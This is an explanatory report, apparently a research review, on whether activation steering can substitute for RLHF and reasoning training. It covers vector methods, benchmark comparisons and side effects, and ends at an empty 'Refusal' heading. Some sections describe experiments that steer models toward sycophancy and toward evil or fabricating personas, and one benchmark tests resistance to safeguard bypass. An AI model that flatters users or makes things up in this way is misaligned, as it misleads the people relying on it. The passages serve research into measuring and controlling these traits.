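# Can activation steering replace RLHF or other training for complex reasoning?

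## What steering and training each change in a model

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves without retraining it. While the model generates text, the program running it adds a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state. Depending on the vector, the model may refuse fewer requests, sound warmer, or recheck its own working more often. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets.

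Developers normally change a model's behaviour by training it further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Adding a ready-made vector to a running model takes almost no compute by comparison, which raises the question of how far steering could replace training. The hard case is complex reasoning, meaning problems whose answer depends on many steps, each building on the last. In practice this mostly means mathematics, because that is what researchers have tested.

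### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, the program picks one, and the computation runs again with that token added to the text. A long solution can take thousands of these rounds. Each round uses all the earlier tokens as input, so a small change early on can make the rest of the solution very different.

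To generate each token, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. It carries a vector for every token, called the residual stream, through the whole stack. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, this vector has 2,560 numbers. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Later layers get their input from the stream, so an edit at one layer affects everything computed above it.

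### The steering formula

Steering at one layer is a single addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at that layer, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the steering strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction, and α = 0 leaves h unchanged.

The vector has to come from somewhere. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early work on the method, researchers took a pair of prompts, for example one expressing love and one expressing hate, and subtracted the activations of one from those of the other. A single pair differs in much besides the property of interest, so averaging over many examples makes sense, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting "difference-in-means" vector as widely used. The recipe is to run the model on examples that show a behaviour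 and on examples that do not, record h at the same layer each time, average each group, and subtract:

v = (mean of h with the behaviour) − (mean of h without it)

Suppose the stream had only three numbers. It averages (2, 1, 0) over the examples with the behaviour and (0, 1, 1) over those without it, so v = (2, 0, −1). Partway through a new answer, the stream is (1, 3, 2). With α = 0.5, the program adds (1, 0, −0.5), and the stream becomes (2, 3, 1.5). The middle number stays the same because its average is the same in both groups.

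The vector v has length √5, about 2.24, and a longer vector in the same direction would push harder at the same α. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) therefore rescales every vector to length 1, so that α alone sets the strength. Not every paper does this, so an α of 0.5 may be a much bigger push in one paper than in another.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) provides an example closer to reasoning. It computes a vector for backtracking, which means abandoning one approach and trying another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, wrote out solutions, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences where it backtracked. The vector is the average of the activations at chosen positions in the backtracking examples, minus the average over all the examples. Computing it involves no optimisation.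 This report calls any vector derived from activations in this way a "computed vector".

A trained vector is instead learned through gradient descent or reinforcement learning while the model's weights stay frozen. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, placed one vector at the end of every layer. They sampled several solutions to each mathematics problem, gave a reward only when the correct answer appeared in a box, and adjusted the vectors to make rewarded solutions more likely. Such vectors are tiny; Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, train one for each of 16 layers of Qwen3-4B, a total of 40,960 numbers, or about a hundred-thousandth of the model's size.

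Fixed steering adds the same vector at the same strength at every token position. In a typical setup, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, at layer 40, roughly halfway up the network. It always selects the most probable next token so that any difference in the output comes from α, and it uses a run with α = 0 as a control.

The same steering vector can have different effects. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect depends on the activations the vector is added to and on what later layers compute from the sum. For example, if a later layer passes on only positive values, adding 1 to −0.3 gives 0.7, which gets through, but adding 1 to −3 gives −2, which does not.

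In conditional steering, the direction, strength or timing depends on what the model is doing at that moment. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) use 5 to 15 trained vectors, one for each kind of reasoning step. They run a base model, which here means a model before any training in reasoning, alongside its reasoning-trained counterpart. When the two models agree on the next token, the program outputs it. When they disagree, a classifier uses the reasoning-trained model's activations to pick a vector, a small network sets the strength, and the program steers the base model. For pairs in which the reasoning-trained model was trained with reinforcement learning, the program steers only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens.

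### What training changes

Training changes a model's weights, which has a different effect from adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, as steering does. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by 2, an input of 3 gives 6. Raising the weight to 2.1 gives 6.3, and so does keeping the weight at 2 and adding 0.15 to the input. But on an input of 10, the new weight gives 21, while the same addition gives 20.3.

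In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared steering with retraining in the kind of layer most current models use. They found that for small changes, the two have effects with nearly the same algebraic form, provided that what steering adds can vary with the input. They also found that each can do things the other cannot. Retraining a layer's output weights doesn't change the part of the stream that bypasses the layer, while steering after the layer changes both that part and the layer's output together.

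*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's judgements of which answers are better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. This mostly changes the style of the model's answers. In Lambert's example, a large base model given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" names George W. Bush, then continues with rambling text that looks like it was scraped from the web. A model with RLHF and other post-training names him, adds his dates in office, and stops. Lambert also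 credits preference training with some gain in capability, though a smaller one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. If the problem is to sum the primes below 20, a short program checks whether the final answer is 77 and returns 1 or 0. For code, the check is a set of tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in four is right, its credit is about +1.7 and each wrong attempt's is about −0.6. If all four are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) try to fix this weakness by using steering vectors during training, in *Steering Vectors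 as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first successful uses of RLVR-style training in deployed models.

In distillation the student does not have to find the solution. Another model, usually one that has already been through a good deal of RLVR, writes out its reasoning, and the student trains to predict that text token by token. The supply can be very large: one public collection that Cai and colleagues use holds 3.2 million long solutions to 540,000 problems. RLVR can only reinforce what the model itself produced, whereas distillation can push it toward solutions it would rarely or never have written. (In a newer variant the student writes and the teacher scores each token, which narrows that difference.)

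LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits which numbers training may change, and developers can combine it with RLHF, RLVR or distillation. Training leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and fits two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 2,560 by 2,560, it has about 6.6 million entries, while A and B at rank 8 have 40,960 in total. Cai and colleagues train the same number of values across all their steering vectors for Qwen3-4B. But LoRA adds BAh, which changes with the matrix's input h, whereas fixed steering adds the same vector v every time. Sinii and colleagues therefore say that LoRA adapters "may be viewed as adaptive steering vectors".

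Most experiments on steering for reasoning compare it with RLVR or distillation, not RLHF. Sinii and colleagues compare their vectors with full training on the same correct-answer reward. The teacher models in Cai and colleagues' main experiments also learned from verifiable rewards. Venhoff and colleagues test nine model pairs. The trained model came from reinforcement learning on the base model in four pairs, from distillation in four, and from a mixture in one. None of these experiments isolates the effect of preference training, so the evidence on reasoning is almost entirely about whether steering can replace other kinds of training. RLHF was never the main source of reasoning ability in these models, so this gap matters less than it may seem.

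### What would count as a substitute

People who say that steering can replace training may mean quite different things by it. The weakest claim is about the average score: the steered model gets about as many test problems right as the trained one. The usual measure is the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (steered score − base score) / (trained score − base score)

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Venhoff and colleagues report accuracy of 71.5 per cent for the base model Qwen2.5-7B, 90.7 for the steered version and 93.4 for the trained one. Steering gained 19.2 points and training gained 21.9, so steering recovered about 88 per cent of the gap between the base and trained models. Elsewhere in their results, this percentage exceeds 100 when the steered model beats the trained one and falls below zero when steering lowers accuracy.

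The share of the gap between the base and fully trained model that steering recovers is sensitive to the base score, which can vary widely between papers. Sinii and colleagues report 0.63 per cent on GSM8K for the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Venhoff and colleagues report 51.9 per cent for a base model of the same name. The most likely reason is that Sinii and colleagues count an answer only if it is in the required box, whereas Venhoff and colleagues have another language model judge whether it is right. The trained vectors of Sinii and colleagues score 73.84 per cent, against 78.91 for full training, so they recover 94 per cent of the gap with a base of 0.63 but 81 per cent with a base of 51.9. Mixing numbers from two papers gives only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a good part of some headline recoveries comes from the model learning where to write its answer.

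The results with the best average scores give little support to the more demanding claim that steering needs no training run anywhere. Cai and colleagues recover over 85 per cent of the gain on most of their tasks, but they learn their vectors from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues need the trained model running alongside the base model for every answer. Sinii and colleagues need no trained teacher, but they still run reinforcement learning, which involves sampling and marking solutions. Even the backtracking vector, which took no optimisation, comes from text that a distilled model wrote. None of these methods lets a developer skip training, though all of them could still save storage or teach us something about what training does.

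Someone deploying a model most needs to know whether steering is as reliable as training on new inputs. Average scores don't show this, because two models can both score 80 per cent while one of them fails unpredictably. The difference-of-means recipe also relies on averages. In the worked example, the first number averaged 2 with the behaviour and 0 without it. The recipe returns the same vector whether the three examples with the behaviour have values of 2, 2 and 2 or 8, −1 and −1, even though a single outlier supplies the whole difference in the second case. One check, used in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), is to project every example onto the line through the two means and see how well the groups separate. If they overlap heavily, the vector describes a difference between averages that many individual inputs do not share.

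## Three answers to the question and what divides them

People who work on steering have given three answers to whether it can replace reasoning training. Some say training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, and that a vector can bring them out too. Others say steering only amplifies what the model already computes, which works for tone or caution but not for working through a problem. A third group treats a trained vector as a very small form of fine-tuning, so for them the question is how small the trained part can be. Hardly anyone holds any of these views without qualification, and several researchers whose results support them made narrower claims.

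### Training brings out what is already there

The case for replacing training with steering has three premises:

1. The base model can already reason its way through the problems, and reinforcement learning makes it do so more often.
2. Making an existing behaviour more common takes much less information than teaching a new one.
3. A vector at each layer, added at every token, can hold that information.

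If all three are true, training the vectors should work about as well as training the weights.

Sinii and colleagues come closest to arguing this. They were motivated partly by results suggesting that reasoning training is "only amplifying the reasoning behaviors already present in the base models". Their trained vectors roughly matched full training on mathematics in nearly every model they tried. Cai and colleagues used one fixed vector per layer to get most of the gain that reinforcement learning produces. In image generation, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that vectors trained by reinforcement learning produced larger gains than full training did.

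A follow-up by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, suggests one way a constant vector can improve a long solution so much. The vector at the last layer acted mostly on the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. An answer that opens with "Step" will probably continue as a worked solution. The model could already write worked solutions, so the vector only had to make it start one.

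Sinii and colleagues treat the success of steering as evidence that the ability was already in the model, so it would be circular to then use that conclusion to argue that steering must work. The evidence is weaker than the parameter counts suggest. Their vectors for a 14-billion-parameter model contain about 245,000 numbers. That is a tiny share of the model, but at two bytes each it comes to about half a megabyte, as much as the text of a full-length novel, which could be enough to hold something new. In their abstract, Sinii and colleagues claim a tighter "upper bound on the parameter budget" for this kind of reasoning, meaning that reaching these scores requires training at most this many numbers, wherever the ability came from.

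The boldest version of the argument comes from a small replication project posted online in 2025. Its author steered small Llama 3.2 models with a vector computed from reasoning questions and memory questions. The steered models were more accurate than the instruction-tuned version and nearly as accurate as a model trained for reasoning. The author suggested that steering might achieve the results of expensive RLHF without any training.

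This result is weak evidence. The steered model and the reasoning model both scored about 23 per cent, so the steered model only matched a poor result. The experiment also had no random-vector control to show whether steering with any vector of that size would change the score. The author acknowledged these gaps and had little confidence that the method could replace RLHF in general. The author also listed long chains of thought, the case this question is about, among those where the method would probably fail.

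### Steering turns up what the model already computes

Sinii and colleagues also mention that researchers usually see steering vectors as "feature amplifiers rather than creators of novel behaviors". People who doubt that steering can replace reasoning training share this view but differ over what reasoning requires.

Making a model sound formal takes much the same steering at the first word as at the five-hundredth, but in a multi-step problem the right next step keeps changing. To solve 3x + 5 = 20, a model first subtracts 5 to get 3x = 15, then divides by 3. A vector that makes the model more inclined to subtract helps with the first step and interferes with the second. A vector for checking one's work might help with both, but it wouldn't determine which step is correct. Fixed steering can therefore set how a model works, but the procedure has to come from somewhere else.

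Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) make the most careful version of this point in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. We can judge whether an answer is truthful or flattering once it is complete, but the correctness of reasoning can "change at multiple token positions within a single trace", for example when a model reaches a dead end and then backtracks. Correctness at each point depends on whether the current state can still lead to a solution or the model has to go back. Researchers therefore have many choices about where to steer, because the useful signal could be at any token, in any layer, and in any component of that layer. In the small puzzle-solving model they trained for the purpose, they found no direction that dependably improved reasoning.

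Other researchers have raised accuracy indirectly, by steering models to reflect less or switch approach less often. Nwadike and colleagues accept that this can work, but argue that a vector optimised directly for correct answers should then find the same changes in behaviour and get the same benefit. This is a reasonable expectation, but it assumes that the optimiser can find these changes and that the model has bad habits to correct. A large model that second-guesses every line is easy to improve this way, but a small model trained only on one puzzle may not be.

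They say that familiar linear methods may miss the structure that matters, and they call for non-linear ones. They don't conclude that steering cannot do reasoning, so conditional steering remains a possibility.

A forum commenter writing about steering for AI safety similarly argued that vectors work better the more the training data covered the behaviour you want, and the better you understand what you are aiming for. The point extends naturally to mathematics. Ordinary text is full of people rechecking their sums, so a model can learn from it what rechecking looks like. If a problem needs a method the model has never learned, steering has nothing to amplify.

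This position is weak where it infers that a constant vector has a constant effect. The same vector can have different effects on different lines, depending on the state it is added to. Suppose the model already leans toward subtracting on the first line and dividing on the second, but does neither reliably. A vector that strengthened the model's existing tendency toward the correct step would help on both lines. The algebra example counts against fixed steering only if no such vector exists, which researchers can test.

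### Trained steering is a small kind of fine-tuning

Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, don't treat steering and training as rivals. They write any steering method as adding some change δh to the model's state h, and then compare methods by how freely δh can vary:

- A fixed vector: δh = v.
- A linear function of the state: δh = W₁W₂ᵀh + b, where W₁ and W₂ are thin matrices and b is a constant vector.
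- A non-linear function: δh = W_d φ(W_u h), where φ is a curved function applied between two small matrices.
- An "oracle": δh = h_trained − h_base, the exact difference between the trained model's state and the base model's.

At the far end of this list, the steered model is equivalent to the trained model, because adding the oracle replaces the steered model's state with the trained model's. This saves nothing, since computing the oracle requires the trained model, but it shows that steering can match training in principle. If a steering method gets close enough to the trained model's state at every layer, its output will be close too. Whether steering can replace training then depends on how much freedom δh needs to get that close.

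The limit on a fixed vector that showed up when a weight rose from 2 to 2.1 holds for a whole layer too. If training changes the layer's weights W by δW, its output changes by (δW)h, while steering the input changes the output by Wδh. For the two to match, we need

Wδh = (δW)h

for every h that comes up. A fixed vector keeps the left-hand side constant while the right-hand side varies. In terms of squared error, the best that a constant can do is match the average of the changes that training makes, and everything that varies around that average is lost. Cai and colleagues explain their own results in much the same way. Fixed vectors did well when the teacher model came from reinforcement learning and much worse with the other teachers they tried. When the gap between teacher and student was large, full training came out ahead of LoRA, and LoRA ahead of the vector.

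Adila and Cooper also found that the oracle's changes mostly lay within a small number of directions, but that a linear rule was not enough to choose among them. When they replaced the oracle with the best such rule, the perfect match disappeared, and the result was no better than an existing steering method.

A rank-1 LoRA can also act as a steering vector. It computes one number from the state and adds a fixed direction multiplied by that number. Another forum commenter noted that many models have a direction in which the state is large and almost the same for every input. If the LoRA computes its number along that direction, the number stays within about 6 per cent of 1, so the LoRA adds practically the same vector every time. You can write such a LoRA by hand, without training it.

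In his blog post *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu adds prompting to the comparison and estimates how much extra memory each method uses. For a 7-billion-parameter model with about 4,000 tokens of context, he puts it at about 0.02 per cent for a steering vector, 0.4 per cent for a rank-8 adapter and 2.5 per cent for a 100-token prompt. These are all small, and Wu concludes that efficiency is a weak argument for steering, especially as steering methods still do worse than prompting on AxBench. That benchmark tests things like getting a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer, so its results are weak evidence about reasoning. Wu does see a use for steering where a model has to suppress a behaviour even when users write prompts to elicit it. Trained weights take no more memory or compute to run than the base model's, so steering can save resources only in training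 and storage.

Adila and Cooper got close to full fine-tuning with 0.04 per cent of the parameters, but they compared against supervised fine-tuning in small models, and they list reinforcement learning as something still to try. Combining the two approaches was also only an idea at that point: "What happens if we optimize in both spaces together?" Wu doesn't discuss combining them.

This position also succeeds partly because it defines steering broadly. In their later paper, Adila and colleagues let the steering update be any learned function of the model's state. Once "steering" includes small networks trained by gradient descent, the question becomes whether a small trained part can replace a large one, and LoRA has already shown that it often can. That is useful to know, but steering defined this way still requires training, and many people were first drawn to steering by the hope of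 skipping training altogether.

### An early dispute over whether steering adds to fine-tuning

The argument over how steering and fine-tuning fit together began on an online forum in 2023, well before anyone had trained vectors for mathematics. It concerned sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A steering researcher praised a result in which a vector had reduced sycophancy beyond what Meta's own fine-tuning had achieved. A sceptic replied that Meta had probably never trained against sycophancy, and that doing so would eliminate it.

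Around the end of that year, the steering researchers ran an experiment to settle the matter. They computed a vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers, one sycophantic and one not, a method called contrastive activation addition. They also fine-tuned a single layer of a Llama 2 chat model on the same data, once toward the sycophantic answers and once away from them. They then had each version write free-form answers to new questions, with the vector added, subtracted or left out. Another model, Claude 2, judged what share of the answers were sycophantic:

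| Fine-tuning | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| None | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Away from sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Combining the two methods clearly increased sycophancy more than either did alone. Fine-tuning alone raised the rate by 4.5 points, the vector alone by 14, and both together by 24.5, which is more than the sum. When the aim was to reduce sycophancy, as a developer would want, fine-tuning alone lowered the rate to 2 per cent, the vector alone to 1 per cent, and both together to 2 per cent.

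The researcher announced that steering beat fine-tuning on the same data and that the benefits stacked. Critics replied that the sceptic had been right, because fine-tuning had nearly eliminated sycophancy and adding steering made no measurable difference. The researcher answered that the prediction had been that the benefits would stack, not that steering would win, and that both methods had brought sycophancy too close to zero for any stacking to be visible. He offered to repeat the test on harder questions. Both sides describe the numbers correctly, but the test was too easy to show whether adding steering to fine-tuning reduces sycophancy further.

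The comparison also put fine-tuning at some disadvantage, because the fine-tuned models had learned to pick a letter, A or B, and Claude 2 then judged them on whole paragraphs. One commenter pointed out that nobody had trained a model directly on sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies, or used reinforcement learning.

The researcher also gave a theoretical argument for steering. When a developer trains a model to answer A, the push on the model's score for A is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives A. The push is 0.2 at p = 0.8 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99, so further training on the same data soon has little effect. The steering vector comes from the difference between the model's internal states when it chooses A and when it chooses B. That difference can stay large even when the model always picks A, so the researcher thought steering could get more out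 of the same examples. Commenters suggested that better training objectives might close the gap, such as giving more weight to answers the model finds unlikely or training on the preference between the two answers.

The researcher also suggested, while warning that this might be wrong, that fine-tuning rewires the model's machinery, whereas steering puts the model in a different mood, so that it uses its existing machinery differently. Doubters say almost exactly the same thing about reasoning, though this researcher is one of steering's keenest supporters. If this view is right, steering should add to fine-tuning when the goal is to change the model's manner, but contribute little when the model lacks the procedure a task requires.

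### Five questions that divide the answers

1. **Is the ability already in the base model?** Both supporters and doubters tend to think of a vector as an amplifier. If reinforcement learning mostly makes good solutions more frequent, an amplifier may be enough. If it teaches the model steps that it could not produce before, an amplifier has nothing to work on.

2. **Can a fixed vector hold the change?** This depends on how much of what training does is the same for every input. The answer could differ between reinforcement learning and distillation, even if the two produce equally good models.

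3. **Can something supply the timing?** If the useful push changes from step to step, a program has to decide when to steer and in which direction. The decision might come from a simple rule or a small classifier. If it can only come from a model that has already been through reasoning training, steering hasn't replaced that training.

4. **Does correctness have a direction?** If a model represents "this line of reasoning is on track" as a direction, and pushing along it makes the reasoning better, then the algebra objection fails. The right step could keep changing while the right push stayed the same. Being able to read such a direction from the activations is not enough, because the model may not use it when choosing what to write.

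5. **Is the result reliable?** Even a steered model with a good average score could drift over a solution thousands of tokens long. All three arguments are mainly about what steering can achieve at its best, so none of them tells a developer how often it will go wrong.

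## Response style, refusal and calibration

If a steering vector mainly amplifies what a model already does, it should be good at changing the style of a reply, whether the model refuses, and how much confidence its answers express. RLHF shapes all three, but a developer can also influence them with an instruction in the prompt, so steering has to be compared with prompting as well as with training. *On representation steering* puts the extra computation for a 400-token instruction at only 0.24 per cent once the context reaches about 4,000 tokens. Since steering can't save much computation over prompting, it has to work better to be worth using instead.

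### Early wins over weak prompts

A 2023 study that steered Llama 2 toward and away from sycophancy also compared the steering vector with few-shot prompting, which puts a few example answers ahead of the question. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the sycophantic examples had almost no effect, while the vector had a strong one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the sycophantic examples increased sycophancy more than the vector did. Strangely, the non-sycophantic examples seemed to increase it too.

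Critics blamed the prompts, arguing that an honest answer to one question doesn't show a model that it is meant to avoid flattery, and that nobody had tried telling it not to flatter. The researchers agreed that they hadn't optimised the prompts. They had also used a system prompt asking for "helpful, honest and concise" answers in every test, which probably made the comparison less clear.

Mark Kurzeja and a colleague at Google DeepMind saw something similar with much stronger models when they trained vectors to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful. They used preference optimisation, a relative of RLHF that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and they trained on 256 of the questions.

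In the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 points from about 75 per cent. LoRA gained 17.8 points from the same 256 questions but trained far more parameters, and putting all the questions in the prompt gained only 4 points. After Google updated the model, the vector raised accuracy by 17.6 points to 92.6 per cent, but prompting with the 256 examples reached 95 per cent and LoRA did at least as well. The vector worked as well as before, but the new model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. A team inside Google that had strongly preferred the steered model now strongly preferred one with a written system prompt.

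Early on, the vector had also seemed to help on a second benchmark, for spotting made-up answers, until the researchers discovered that the labels for right and wrong answers were reversed. They also came to doubt TruthfulQA, because a vector might score well on it by picking up superficial patterns in the questions. When the first version of the model reasoned step by step before answering, the vectors helped slightly on TruthfulQA but lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The team described the project's result as "largely negative".

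### Format and length

Format is a cleaner test than truthfulness because a program can check the result. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for instructions such as writing in lower case or answering in JSON, using the activations at the last token of each request with and without the instruction.

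They also adjusted the strength at every token so that the amount of the vector in the residual stream matched its usual level when the prompt included the instruction. If the usual level is 8, the program adds 5 when the current level is 3 and subtracts 1 when it is 9.

Without a written instruction, four open models of up to 9 billion parameters met the format requirement about 10 per cent of the time, by chance. Steering raised this to about 30 per cent. Writing the instruction in the prompt raised it to between 60 and 90 per cent, so steering produced well under half the gain that prompting did. Using both improved results noticeably further in two of the four models.

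Steering was more impressive for controlling length, because a developer may want an intermediate length and can adjust the steering strength to get it, while a written instruction to be brief has no equivalent setting. Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector for brevity and asked Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, for a film plot involving dreams, fist fights and a superpower. The model wrote 324 words without steering, and 228, 203, 81 and 23 words at strengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40 respectively.

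Steering did little for another type of instruction, which told the model to end its reply with a particular sentence. The sentence was different in each request, so averaging over many requests lost it. A vector computed from instructions like "do not use the word *step*" made the model more likely to write "step", presumably because the word itself was the main thing those prompts had in common. To ban the word, the researchers had to compute a vector for including it and subtract that vector.

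### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a much larger scale. It used 500 concepts for each of four test sets, with 144 training examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept. A typical task was to answer an ordinary request while including terms related to apple trees. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency.

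The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model gets no credit for a good answer that never mentions apple trees or for gibberish that mentions them.

The steering methods had an advantage in this test. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the requests and scored it on the other half, whereas prompting and fine-tuning got a single attempt. Prompting still came first, averaging 0.894 over two Gemma-2 models. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, though it was tested only on the smaller model and 20 concepts, and LoRA scored 0.615. The best trained vector scored 0.543, and the computed vector scored 0.239. With every steering method, increasing the strength made the replies less relevant.

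Vectors from sparse autoencoders did even worse, at 0.165. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to split a model's activations into many separate features, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and name the features, which brought the vectors close to LoRA's score. So at least part of the original failure came from picking the wrong vectors.

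The AxBench team also found a better way to train vectors, described in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They used pairs of replies to the same request, one with the concept and one without. They trained each vector so that adding it favoured the reply with the concept and removing its direction favoured the one without. On Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters, the vector scored 1.269, LoRA trained in the same way scored 0.982, and prompting scored 1.547. The three methods ranked in the same order on the 12-billion-parameter model.

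The win over LoRA may be weak evidence. LoRA also scored lower on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 2-billion one, which is odd because it normally benefits from a better starting model, and the researchers say a longer search for good settings might improve its scores. Prompting's lead on the larger models is harder to dismiss.

### Training a vector to copy a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried to close the gap by studying how an instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations. They had a model write a reply under an instruction to flatter the user, then ran the reply through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted the activations at each token. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas fixed steering applies the same strength at every token.

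They therefore let the strength depend on the model's state:

h' = h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here w and b are trained parameters that control how strongly the vector is applied. At α = 1, the program adds 2.5v if w·h + b is 2.5, and nothing if it is −1. In the version that did best on personas, Heyman and Vandeputte trained v, w and b to reproduce the activations that the prompt had caused. They used only coherent replies in which the prompt had worked, so steering could in principle become more dependable than the prompt.

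They tested this on three unpleasant personas: evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up. To keep the comparison fair, they set each method's strength so that its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, then measured how strongly the trait came through on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
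| Trained vector, one layer, varying strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, every layer, fixed strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, every layer, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Training the vector and adding one at every layer made most of the difference. Once every layer had a vector, varying the strength from token to token hardly mattered. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that when the strength is the same at every token, later layers move the effect to the tokens where it belongs. Fixed steering can therefore have quite a selective effect.

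The new method also beat prompting on AxBench. These scores are all for the sets of concepts drawn from layer 20 of each model:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Computed vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained on preference pairs | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA trained on preference pairs | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.714 | not tested |
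| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Prompt-copying vectors, every layer, fixed strength | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Prompt-copying vectors, every layer, varying strength | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Steering had more trouble reproducing the effect of format instructions. On the same kind of checkable tasks that Stolfo and colleagues used, the best steering without a written instruction followed the format 69.0 per cent of the time in Phi-3 and 71.9 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, against 72.5 and 85.7 per cent for prompting. Computed vectors had reached only roughly 30 per cent. But some instructions include a number, such as asking for three sections, and a single vector for "use sections" can't specify how many. Combining steering with the prompt worked best, raising Phi-3 to 89.8 per cent with a small loss of coherence. *Steer Like the LLM* deals with one instruction at a time, so it doesn't yet replace the long system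 prompts that real products use.

### The side effects of a stronger style

AxBench penalises irrelevant or clumsy replies, but a steered model could write well and still be worse at arithmetic or easier to trick. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a wider range of side effects for 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the two Gemma-2 models. The researchers tested knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction-following, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards. They rescaled eleven measures of damage and averaged them.

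Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more damage on this average. The same was true of the prompt-copying method, which raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2 on the 9-billion-parameter model but caused average damage of 0.12 on the rescaled measures.

Fine-tuning had side effects too. In one set of tests on the 2-billion model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11, both out of 2. LoRA raised the concept score by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.30, while prompt-copying steering raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48. The methods that expressed the concept more strongly therefore also lost more relevance. A developer who wants the concept to dominate every reply might accept that loss. The tests used only one strength of prompt, so they don't show how much a more insistent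 prompt would reduce relevance.

Yang and colleagues also gave the models requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish after training the steering in English. Prompting kept all of its overall benefit. LoRA and prompt-copying each kept about 92 per cent, and the computed vector kept 46 per cent. Replies steered with the computed vector still brought up the concept about as often as before, but they were less fluent and less relevant.

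These results make well-trained steering a reasonable alternative to a small fine-tuning run for changing style, but they don't show that it can replace RLHF. Almost all the models tested had already been through instruction tuning, usually followed by preference training, and the fine-tuning used for comparison taught a single concept from a small set of examples. Stolfo and colleagues did steer two base models, but for the smaller one, vectors from its instruction-tuned version worked better. Using those vectors transfers some of the effects of instruction tuning to the base model, but still requires an instruction-tuned model.

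### Refusal

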